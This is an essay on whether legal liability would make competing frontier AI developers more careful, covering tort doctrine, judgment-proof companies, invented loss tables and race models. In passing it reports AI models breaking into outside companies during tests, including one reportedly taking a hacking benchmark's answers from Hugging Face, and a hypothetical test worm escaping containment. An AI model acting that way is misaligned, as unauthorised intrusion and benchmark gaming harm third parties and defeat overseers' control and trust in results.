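# Does Legal Liability Make Competing AI Developers More Careful?

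## The argument that liability would change little

Legal liability for artificial intelligence is the duty of a company that builds or runs an AI system to pay the people it harms. In the United States, most of that duty comes from tort law, the largely court-made rules that let injured people sue whoever caused the injury. Interest in tort law as a safety tool grew in 2026 after AI models broke into outside companies' computers during tests. By October, Kahn (2026) described growing support for making AI companies pay for harm regardless of fault in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* covers a bipartisan group of senators who want both civil and criminal liability. These proposals mainly target frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models,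 such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Many people who worry about AI catastrophes doubt that lawsuits would help, because frontier developers already have strong reasons to avoid a disaster. If a Microsoft model did a billion dollars of damage, Microsoft would suffer badly whether or not anyone sued. If a model that Meta had released for anyone to download did the damage, the whole open-model movement would suffer too. Most forms of liability would add little to these incentives, especially a duty to pay only after the catastrophe. Mandatory insurance would go further, but each developer would then have to persuade an insurer that its risks were acceptable before going ahead, which amounts to licensing. These sceptics think advocates of liability should instead say openly that AI poses extreme risks and argue for direct rules.

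### Four claims that can come apart

The argument is usually made together with a point about competition. Combined, they contain four claims: developers already have a lot at stake, liability would add little to that, competition penalizes developers for being cautious, and direct rules work better than liability. A reader can accept some of these and reject others.

Existing stakes are what a developer and its leaders would lose in an accident even if no court got involved, including customers, investors, staff and, in the extreme case, their own lives. There is some sign that the leaders feel these stakes. Kahn relays a news report, which cited no specific sources, that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have been privately rehearsing how to handle the backlash after a large AI-caused incident, though that is different from working to prevent one. The size of the stakes depends on who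 gets hurt. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that users who are harmed can take their business elsewhere. A hospital that isn't a customer can't do that if it loses power because a stranger's AI agent attacked the grid.

The argument is that liability adds little deterrence, meaning that developers would take nearly as much care without it. This has good support for the largest harms. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who imagines an attacker using an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion at the time, so it would be insolvent long before the victims had recovered their losses. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. It cannot pay everything a court could order, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.

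Ball's example supports the sceptics less than it appears to. Ball concludes that companies have too little incentive to prevent catastrophes, whereas the sceptical argument starts from the claim that they have plenty. Losing $800 billion would wipe out Anthropic's shareholders, yet that is about a sixth of the harm in the example. Insolvency caps what a court can take, but it caps what shareholders can lose on their existing stakes at the same point. Below that limit, a frontier developer could pay for a wide range of harms. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) mentions that Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds toward a $1.5 billion settlement, a painful sum but one the company can survive. For harms in that range, nobody can show by logic alone that liability adds little.

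The argument also rests on race pressure, the private gain from moving faster than rivals. A developer that holds a model back for three more months of testing immediately loses customers and ground to rivals, which matters more to it than a lawsuit that might come years later or may never come. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) also warn in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that one company's irresponsible practices might weaken other companies' incentives to behave well. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, told a committee of the House of Commons of Canada in 2025 that liability could be a useful tool on the way to more powerful systems but would not "solve the incentives for racing for superintelligence" (transcript on openparliament.ca).

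The leaders of AI companies could themselves die in a catastrophe, yet they are not slowing down. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that a person can badly want humanity to survive and still expect to personally gain more than they lose by taking a small extra risk. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. In the model, a disaster would strike both rivals whichever one caused it, so it doesn't affect when either decides to deploy, however terrible it would be. If that is right, the developers' own lives, which sound like the strongest stake the sceptics cite, restrain the race least. Tan counts private liability among the remedies because it raises the cost of unsafe deployment for the company that deploys.

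The remaining claim is that direct rules work better. Ex ante regulation means rules that apply before any harm, such as safety standards and mandatory tests. Its strictest form is licensing, under which an activity may not begin or continue without a regulator's approval. Van der Merwe and colleagues partly agree with the sceptics, and would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They see liability as a stopgap until regulation arrives and as a supplement afterwards, since a company that expects to pay victims has one more reason to obey the rules. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, criticises investors and politicians on the opposite side, who offer liability as a reason to have no new regulation. Commercial aviation has both liability and regulation. So even if direct rules are better, and the case for licensing is strongest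 where the harm is irreversible, it does not follow that liability changes little.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law would have to make insurance compulsory because a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring debts it will never pay. According to Tufts Now, insurers often doubt that they can cover large AI losses at all, because they lack reliable data on incidents and fear enormous claims. Compulsory catastrophe cover could therefore work as a ban until some insurer agreed to write a policy. Still, an insurer sets a price, whereas a licensing authority approves or refuses, and van der Merwe and colleagues think a premium due now could influence a company more reliably than a speculative future lawsuit. They add that insurers usually insist on a cap, which leaves the worst outcomes outside the policy.

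### What an injured person has to prove

Van der Merwe and colleagues use a hypothetical accident to show how a damages claim works. Researchers at an AI company ask a new model to write a sophisticated computer worm, to find out whether it can. The worm escapes the test environment through a weakness in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. To get compensation, the owner of a wrecked machine has to establish a duty, a breach, causation and damages.

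Duty is usually easy to establish. Tort law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people or property that their activities foreseeably put at risk, and this duty protects the machine's owner even without a contract with the company. The company breached the duty if it failed to take that care. The owner would point to the weak containment, and a court would give a lot of weight to any safety statute or industry standard that the company had ignored.

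Causation is the link between the breach and the loss. The worm leaves a fairly clear trail, but many AI harms would not. If a thief used a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim might never learn that AI was involved. A court can also find that a third party broke the causal link by misusing the model in a way the developer could not have foreseen, and American states differ on how readily their courts do so. The last element, damages, requires a loss that a court can express in money. Ruined machines qualify, but the distortion of an election by AI-written falsehoods mostly does not.

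Those are the parts of a negligence claim. Under negligence, the ordinary rule, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the owner doesn't have to prove breach, and the company pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, uses the standard examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. People who do either must pay when someone gets hurt, because the activity is dangerous even when done carefully. Weil wants courts to treat the creation of powerful AI systems the same way.

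Courts may well refuse to impose strict liability on AI makers. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios (*Who pays when AI strays*, 2026) that they are unlikely to do so under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Porcaro (2026) favours strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, but concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the ultrahazardous category for physical injury and property damage, not stolen data. Products liability, a separate set of rules for defective goods, mixes strict and negligence-like tests, and courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product.

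Ordinary damages aim to restore what the victim lost. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant or deter others. Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages after a near miss, an accident that could easily have been a catastrophe but whose damages the developer can pay. This would charge the developer for the risk of catastrophe as well as the harm done.

### How a lawsuit that has not happened can change a decision

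All of this is ex post liability, meaning the duty to pay arises only after someone has been harmed. It prevents harm only if developers anticipate having to pay. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains that training and deploying advanced AI endangers people who have no dealings with the developer. Economists call harms to outsiders externalities when the company causing them doesn't pay for them. A company that expects to pay has a reason to find the dangers, test for them and build protections before release.

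Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of doing $500 million of damage to strangers, and $2 million of extra testing would halve that chance. A developer that expects to pay for the damage would save $2.5 million on average by testing, which is more than the tests cost. A developer that expects to pay nothing will skip the tests unless its existing stakes justify the expense. If victims could trace the damage to the developer and win in only half of such cases, the average saving would fall to $1.25 million, and the tests would no longer pay for themselves.

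So the chance of having to pay matters as much as the size of the bill. The wait matters too. At a Senate hearing in May 2023 Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more. Senator Josh Hawley answered that the threat of it is powerful all the same, and asked how IBM would like to face a suit for a hundred billion dollars. Marcus was willing to keep litigation among the tools but saw gaps in the existing law. Van der Merwe and colleagues share the concern about delay: final judgments often come years after the claim and most viable claims settle first, though they note that the prospect of a long, expensive fight can itself push a company toward care. (Lawsuits may also uncover facts that a company would have kept to itself, whatever the award.)

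A deeper weakness is that the developer has to estimate the 1 per cent risk itself. If it wrongly believes that its model is safe, multiplying the damages tenfold changes almost nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies most eager to release may be the ones that judge their own models safest, however irrationally, and liability leaves that judgment to them.

### Harms that money can repair and harms that it cannot

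In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test turned out to have broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Porcaro, writing soon afterwards, describes the known loss as fairly benign, mainly the answers to a hacking benchmark. Reuters reported that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own model was responsible. A hacked company is close to the ideal case for a lawsuit, because the victim is identifiable, the loss can be measured in money, and the defendant can afford to pay. Such a defendant could also pay for worse hacks. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million from the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023, though the full cost of an attack can exceed the ransom.

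If an AI system helped to kill a million people, money could not restore the dead, and the award would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Weil observes that past that point, the company has no financial reason to care whether the toll is one million or ten million. If the catastrophe destroyed the courts or the human species, nobody could sue. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, distinguishes catastrophes by whether recovery is possible. Economies rebuild after wars and depressions, but extinction removes everything that would have followed, and the people with the most to lose are not yet born and cannot claim damages.

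Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack falls between these cases. The losses are mostly financial, so in principle money could repair them, but no defendant has that much. Compensation can work only if money can repair the harm and the developer can pay.

### Four decisions that liability might move

"More careful" can refer to at least four decisions: how much a developer spends on safety tests, when it releases a model, how fast it pursues research on new capabilities, and whether it builds a given system. Evidence that liability affects one of these decisions doesn't show that it affects the others. A developer could double its testing budget after a lawsuit and still release its model on the planned day, or postpone a release by six months and use that time to train the successor.

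Negligence law affects testing most directly, because a court will look at what checks the company ran. But Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company may avoid investigating its model's dangers, or avoid writing them down, for fear that the record will later help a plaintiff.

Liability has less effect on the release date. Weil argues that a developer which runs all the standard checks before release is unlikely to be liable if someone then defeats the safeguards and uses the model for a massive scam, even if the developer's engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. So negligence law gives a developer that has run those checks little reason to wait for better techniques, and race pressure strongly discourages waiting.

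Liability mostly does not cover the risks of fast capability research. Some of the danger leads to harm that a victim could sue over, as when a model breaks into another company during testing. But speed also causes harm through its effect on rivals. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes enough about its system to help others catch up, which might push the leading companies into hasty releases. If one of those releases injures someone, the victim has no plausible claim against the developer that published the information.

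Weil uses a car accident to illustrate how negligence law treats the decision to build a system at all. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. Strict liability would in principle also affect the decision to take the trip, because the driver would pay for any accident, careful or not. But Weil says this would start to hold back development only when the expected liability rivals the expected benefits. A developer that hopes to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from a system would need to expect liability of the same order before liability alone stopped it from building.

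## What liability adds to one developer's calculation

Suppose a frontier developer has no rivals, so it gives up no ground by taking its time. It still has to decide how much to spend on preventing accidents, and the answer depends on what it expects an accident to cost. A short formula separates the cost that liability creates from the cost the developer would bear anyway:

**expected loss = p(x) × [R + q × min(D, V − R)]**

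Here x is the developer's spending on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. R is the developer's existing stakes in dollars, meaning what it would lose in an accident even without a lawsuit. D is the harm to everyone else, q is the chance that the developer has to pay for that harm, and V is what the company is worth. Victims cannot collect more than what is left of the company after it loses R, so the most they can collect is min(D, V − R), the smaller of the harm and that remainder. Liability adds everything after the plus sign.

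The developer wants to minimize x plus the expected loss, so it spends more on care until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. It takes more care when the sum in the brackets is larger.

### Four invented accidents

Suppose a developer is worth $300 billion, the value investors put on OpenAI in March 2025, and victims have a 30 per cent chance of making it pay. The harms and losses below are made up to show how the calculation works.

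| Accident | Harm to others (D) | Loss without a lawsuit (R) | Liability adds | Addition compared with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent corrupts the records of some small firms, and the press ignores it | $100 million | $5 million | $30 million | six times |
| A cyberattack by an escaped model dominates the news for months | $20 billion | $30 billion | $6 billion | a fifth |
| A disaster drives away most customers, staff and investors | $1 trillion | $270 billion | $9 billion | about 3 per cent |
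| Human extinction | everything | $300 billion | nothing | nothing |

In the trillion-dollar disaster, the company has only $30 billion left by the time anyone wins a judgment, and 30 per cent of that is $9 billion. Extinction destroys the whole company, and nobody is left to sue it.

In dollars, liability adds more to the trillion-dollar disaster than to the corrupted records. The comparison with R is still the one that matters for care, at least under a simple assumption about safety spending. Suppose each further halving of the accident chance costs the developer the same amount. If it spends anything on care at all, it will then stop at a point where the remaining chance is inversely proportional to its loss. Liability multiplies the loss from the corrupted records by seven, so it cuts the chance of that accident to a seventh of what it would otherwise have been. It cuts the chance of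 the cyberattack by a sixth and the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster by about 3 per cent. (Real precautions probably get more expensive as the cheap ones run out, which would make all of these effects smaller.)

So liability adds most where an accident hardly touches the developer's reputation, and least where the harm is greatest. The sceptics are roughly right, then, that it adds little in catastrophes, but their reason, that developers already have enough to lose, holds for only one row of the table. In the cyberattack, the developer loses $30 billion without any lawsuit, more than the $20 billion its victims lose, so it arguably has enough reason to be careful already. In the trillion-dollar disaster, it loses $270 billion and bears none of the other $730 billion of harm. Its incentive to be careful falls far short of the harm, but liability adds little because the company has no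 money left to pay damages.

The result for the corrupted records depends heavily on q, the chance that the developer pays. Accidents that the press ignores often go untraced, and victims who cannot trace the harm cannot sue. If q is 5 per cent, liability adds $5 million, the same as R. For liability to add six times as much, the victims must know who harmed them while the public doesn't know or doesn't care. This might be the case when the victims are small firms with a contract, a log file and a lawyer.

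By contrast, better courts would barely change the trillion-dollar case. Even if victims were certain to win, liability would add only the remaining $30 billion, or 11 per cent of R.

How much liability adds depends heavily on the company's size. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion causes the same disaster and loses $500 billion before anyone sues. It could still pay $1 trillion, so at q = 0.3 liability adds $300 billion, which is 60 per cent of R. Whether a disaster is too big for liability therefore depends on which company causes it, and some of the companies building frontier models are worth trillions.

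### When the company cannot pay

Economists call the limit on what victims can collect the judgment-proof problem. The standard treatment, Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one, since either would take everything they have.

A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to take care and too little reason to avoid dangerous activities altogether. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is thinking of building a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant that it would never have built if it had to pay for the full loss.

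Shavell proves that under strict liability, a person with few enough assets takes no care, and that care then rises with assets. The problem is less severe under negligence, because someone who takes proper care escapes liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. Suppose that a $2,700 precaution would reduce the chance of the $100,000 accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. It is worth taking, because it prevents $8,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the person with $30,000 expects to lose $3,000 without the precaution. With it, they spend $2,700 and still expect to lose $600, a total of $3,300, so they don't take it. Under negligence, they do take it, because spending $2,700 frees them from liability and is less than the $3,000 they would otherwise expect to lose.

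In the formula, q stays the same under strict liability however careful the developer is, but under negligence it drops to zero once the developer has taken the care a court would require. Negligence may therefore produce more care from a developer that could pay part of the harm but not all of it, which is awkward for people who want strict liability for AI precisely because the harms could be enormous. This advantage disappears when the company's assets are tiny next to the harm, because then the company has little to lose even if it skips all precautions. It also depends on the court knowing what proper care is, which is difficult with a technology this new.

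### Which developers could pay $20 billion

One measure of how close real developers are to this limit is whether they could survive a sudden $20 billion claim, which Cristian Trout examined in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025). He chose that figure to test whether insurance would help, because it is about the most coverage any company can buy. He did not mean it as an estimate of how bad an AI accident could get.

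Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, since each had net assets and revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Small companies such as Mistral, worth about $6 billion, and Imbue, worth about $1 billion, failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were harder to judge. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion but reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024, so it probably didn't have the cash. It might have raised the money from investors, or they might have panicked and pushed it into bankruptcy. Trout thought the same of Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion. He considered xAI safer because Elon Musk, the world's richest person, backed it.

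Those valuations are badly out of date, at least for Anthropic. Dean Ball's $5 trillion example is based on a valuation of about $800 billion, roughly thirteen times what Trout used. A $20 billion claim would have been a third of Anthropic's value in Trout's test but is 2.5 per cent of the later figure. A valuation isn't cash, and it would drop after a serious accident, but a company that investors value so highly can usually raise $20 billion. Anthropic therefore looks much more able to pay than it did in Trout's test, though its valuation is still far below $5 trillion.

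Trout concluded that judgment-proofness is not the main problem with the leading developers' incentives, and wrote that this surprised him because he had previously argued the opposite. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that insures AI products, although it did not fund the research. This finding probably does not reflect his employer's interest, because it weakens the best-known argument for making developers buy insurance. His other findings, that insurers could correct the developers' mistakes, deserve more suspicion.

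Trout also asks whether Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. His gut feeling is that they wouldn't. If he is right, this suggests that liability wouldn't change their behavior much either, since it also works by putting more of their companies' money at risk. But this is only a gut feeling about the leaders' attitude to huge gambles, and it is little evidence of whether a safety team would get another $5 million to prevent a $100 million accident.

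### When customers and regulators already punish carelessness

The sceptics' argument resembles one made about ordinary products. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that letting customers sue manufacturers does little for the safety of widely sold goods, mainly because customers stop buying dangerous products. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35 per cent to 5 per cent. Audi's American sales fell by 69 per cent after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves. Many products must also meet safety regulations. Lawsuits can only add to the safety that customers and regulators already produce, and for every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs.

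As evidence, Polinsky and Shavell cite studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, which found no measurable safety gain from liability. But they expect customers to react weakly when harms are small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace, and they think liability is more useful for products that few people buy, because journalists and regulators pay less attention to those.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, a reply in the same journal, the law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky (2010) object that a handful of rough studies that fail to find an effect cannot show that there isn't one. Two earlier reviews of the same research had reached no firm conclusion. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual. A plane that can't stay in the air is useless as well as dangerous, so its maker has strong reason to fix it even without liability. For cars, Goldberg and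 Zipursky cite work by John Graham, who judged that liability had contributed to most of the safety improvements he examined and had sometimes made them happen sooner. They also cite interviews from 1983 in which executives at large firms said liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though the executives often couldn't tell what the courts expected of them.

Goldberg and Zipursky also complain that Polinsky and Shavell hold lawsuits to a much tougher standard than markets and regulators. Customers can take years to learn that a product is dangerous. Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths before the company recalled them. And even if liability and regulation serve the same purpose, that alone is no reason to abolish one rather than the other.

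Goldberg and Zipursky have the stronger argument about the evidence, since the studies are too weak to justify abolishing a whole body of law. But Polinsky and Shavell are right that only the safety that liability adds counts, and that it can be small. Their argument fits some AI products quite well. If a chatbot keeps inventing facts, users notice and complain, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix it whether or not anyone can sue.

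It applies much less well to the accidents that worry people most. Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers can't take their business elsewhere. The hospital blacked out by a stranger's AI agent is in the same position. Trout reaches the same view from a broader survey of economic theory, and one of his examples is a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has bought it, and commits several major cybercrimes.

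But a big enough accident frightens customers even when the victims are strangers, which is why R is $30 billion in the invented cyberattack. So liability to strangers probably adds most when an accident is large enough to be worth suing over but too small or unremarkable to frighten customers.

### Whether existing stakes are enough

The formula treats the developer as one person who owns the company and knows the odds. Real developers have leaders with their own interests and beliefs, so R overstates the strength of existing stakes.

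Leaders weigh what they themselves would lose, which can be a tiny part of the harm. An action that adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction raises a leader's own chance of dying by one point, which is serious for the leader, but it also means 80 million expected deaths among the other eight billion people. A leader who cares about other people will count some of those deaths, but the leader's own risk of dying isn't enough to make them count every one.

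Even the company's own losses may not affect the person making the decision. Trout cites sociological research on why organisations handle rare disasters badly. Managers usually hold a post for a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter, while the disaster they could prevent may not come for decades. A manager who cuts the testing budget will most likely have received a bonus and left before anything goes wrong.

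A developer may also expect the government to rescue it with loans or contracts after a disaster, if the government regards AI as vital to the economy or to national security. R would then be smaller than it looks. Trout's brief look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 found little help of this kind, and he points out that a disaster bad enough to turn the public against AI would make a rescue harder. The prospect of a rescue therefore seems to reduce R only slightly.

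Optimism could matter more, since developers act on their own estimates of the risk. Trout argues that founders of technology startups tend to be unusually confident and fond of risk, partly because venture capitalists look for founders who will gamble on enormous growth. People in general also tend to treat very small chances as zero.

Most of this evidence is about founders in general, and AI leaders are unusual founders. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. But a leader can be pessimistic about the technology and still be too confident in their own company. That overconfidence is what would matter here, and Trout doesn't measure it.

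Liability can make up for some of a leader's optimism, depending on how much it adds to the leader's loss. If, as before, each halving of the risk costs the same, a leader who believes the chance of an accident is an eighth of its true value will stop three halvings short. Liability makes up for nearly all of that mistake in the case of the corrupted records, where it multiplies the loss by seven, but for almost none of it in the trillion-dollar disaster.

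Developers also share a reputation. Most customers know much more about AI in general than about any one company's safety practices, so an accident at one developer can cost all of them business. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years, including those of operators that had nothing to do with it. Trout expects an AI accident on the scale of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States to do similar damage to the AI industry.

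This shared reputation partly weakens a single developer's incentive to be careful, though people sometimes cite it as a reason for care. If a careless company causes an accident that costs the industry $200 billion, and its own share is $30 billion, it doesn't count the other $170 billion when deciding how careful to be. It also benefits from the public trust that its more careful competitors have earned. Ordinary liability doesn't fix this, because courts rarely award damages to companies that only lost business when a competitor's accident scared the public. The developers would have to police one another, as American nuclear operators began to do after Three Mile Island.

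### What lawsuits bring to light

So far R has stayed the same whether or not victims can sue. This understates the effect of liability, because a developer loses its reputation only if people find out what it did. The cause of an AI accident may be unclear even to the developer, as in the Hugging Face break-in. A plaintiff in an American court can force a company to hand over internal documents and make its staff answer questions under oath, and what this reveals may interest customers, journalists and regulators far more than the damages do.

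Suppose that the $30 billion loss in the invented cyberattack is an average. The developer at fault loses $50 billion if the public learns it was responsible, and there is a 60 per cent chance of that. If lawsuits raise that chance to 80 per cent, R rises to $40 billion. Lawsuits would then add $10 billion to the developer's expected loss by revealing its fault, which is more than the $6 billion that liability adds in damages.

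Goldberg and Zipursky make a version of this point against Polinsky and Shavell. Lawsuits produce news stories, news stories prompt regulators to act, and new regulations lead to more lawsuits. Without lawsuits, customers and regulators may do a worse job than they do now. So a developer's existing stakes are partly a product of liability, and a sceptic can't simply treat the two as separate. Goldberg and Zipursky present this effect as likely but don't try to measure it. They also admit that publicity can mislead, as it may have done with lawsuits over silicone breast implants.

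Lawsuits can expose damaging facts about safety, but a settlement can cut that process short. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the company that had built the reactor. As Trout recounts, damaging facts began to come out about the operator's practices and the manufacturer's quality control. Other nuclear plant owners, worried about their shared reputation, pressed the two sides, which abruptly settled out of court.

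AI developers would have the same reasons to settle early and quietly, and a victim offered a generous sum has little reason to refuse it just so the public can learn what happened. Trout warns that a company can also reduce its liability, without preventing any accidents, by destroying records of its own negligence. He cites research which found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who help hide damaging information after an attack. The rules on what a company must record and whether it can settle in secret could therefore affect a developer's care as much as the size of the damages does.

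## How competition changes the calculation

A developer with rivals loses time as well as money by being careful. Most later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its rules. Each developer has a capability, meaning how fast it could build a world-changing AI if it ignored safety. Its only choice is a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety work slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

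Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, its only rival has 0.6, and losing the race is worth nothing. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.35, its score is 0.55. The rival can then cut its own safety to 0.04, score 0.56 and win. It will probably cause a disaster, but a 4 per cent chance of the prize is still better than losing. So the leader can't choose a safety level above 0.3 without being beaten, and the race ends in disaster 70 per cent of the time. Against a rival with a capability of 0.8, the leader's limit would be 0.1, so a closer race is more dangerous.

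The model leaves out liability, but we can add it by making whoever causes the disaster pay damages worth a tenth of the prize. The rival's gamble then loses money on average, so the rival won't try it unless its chance of avoiding disaster is at least 9 per cent. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to 0.39, which cuts the risk from 70 to 61 per cent. Liability makes the leader safer here by discouraging the developer behind it. This works only if the rival has money to lose. A rival without assets gambles exactly as before, and the small companies were the ones that failed Trout's $20 billion test.

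### What a month is worth

The invented developer from the earlier example is worth $300 billion, and the disaster would cost it $270 billion without a lawsuit and another $9 billion in expected damages. In this version, it has rivals and would gain $400 billion by reaching the next generation of AI first. Moving a month earlier raises its chance of getting there first by 5 percentage points, which is worth $20 billion on average, but also raises the chance of the disaster by 1 point. That added risk costs the developer an average of $2.7 billion without liability and $2.79 billion with it, so the developer moves early either way.

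Liability would deter the developer only if the disaster cost it $2 trillion, nearly seven times what the company is worth. Stricter courts can't close that gap, because even if victims were certain to win and took the whole company, the expected loss would be only $3 billion.

Liability would change this decision only if the month raised the developer's chance of the prize by about 0.68 to 0.70 percentage points. With a smaller gain, the developer would wait even without liability, and with a larger one it would move early anyway. The range is wider for a richer company. The $3 trillion company in the earlier example would lose $500 billion even without a lawsuit, and liability would add $300 billion in expected damages, so it would change the company's decision if the gain were between 1.25 and 2 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the examples show that liability works best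 on rich companies in fairly relaxed races.

Competition gives a developer more to lose from precautions that take time, such as holding back a release for more tests. But some precautions only cost money. If the developer can halve the chance of the corrupted-records accident by hiring more engineers, without delaying the release, its rivals don't affect the calculation, and liability still makes its loss from the accident seven times as large. Liability will therefore rarely delay a release in a race, but it could still lead developers to spend more on testing.

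If the developer has two rivals of the same size and the same law covers all three, each still weighs a $20 billion gain against a $2.79 billion cost, so each moves early. Once all three have moved, their chances of winning are back where they started, but the risk of disaster has risen by 3 percentage points, which costs each of them about $8 billion. All three would have done better to wait, but extending liability to every rival doesn't help them do so, because getting ahead is worth as much as before.

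A rule that made all three developers wait a month would remove the $20 billion from the calculation, because none could get ahead of the others. Each would avoid the $8 billion loss, and its only cost would be receiving any prize a month later. At an interest rate of 3 per cent a year, delaying a one-in-three chance of $400 billion by a month costs about $0.3 billion.

### The prize and the shared danger

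In this example, developers hurry because they want the prize and because part of the danger they create falls on their rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each reason matters. Gan models three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts 5 per cent of its computing power into safety research and divides the rest between research on new capabilities and serving customers.

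Computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that reduces its research share still completes the takeoff, only later. Cutting the share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to about 22. The danger rises with the models' capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge grows. A delay gives that knowledge more time to grow, but it also means more months of exposure to dangerous models.

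A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys what all of them own. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a prize, and arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning. A developer that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied.

Gan then asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. If one rule sets the pace for all three developers, delay costs only a month's interest, or 0.25 per cent. A developer deciding for itself also loses some of its chance of the prize, 2.5 per cent a month on Gan's numbers, for a total of 2.75 per cent. If it slows down alone, it removes only its own third of the danger, and two-thirds of the benefit goes to its rivals, which is the hazard externality. A month's delay by all three would therefore have to cut the danger by three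 times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent, before the developer thought its own part worthwhile, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

| What drives the developers | Cut in danger needed for a month's delay | Share of computing spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize and the hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize only | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
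| The hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from putting the 3.1 per cent share into Gan's formula for the arrival date.)

How much of the hurry comes from the prize depends on which force is removed first. Removing the prize contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the chance to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other: a developer that ignores two-thirds of the benefit of its caution gives three times as much weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent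 of the gap.

These shares come from a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research. Gan then set the strength of the contest to produce that half, so the contest's share is whatever the other forces couldn't explain.

The contest matters less when AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap, and its average share over both orders of removal is 44 per cent. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, the model can explain without a contest why developers spend half their computing power on research. People who think AI is less dangerous than Gan's main scenario assumes therefore have more reason to blame the hazard externality.

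### How far liability could slow the race

Gan's model does not include liability or losses to anyone except the developers, so any conclusion about liability drawn from it is an inference. Liability could make a developer give more weight to the danger its speed creates for others, but it would not change the competition itself, because finishing first would be worth as much as before.

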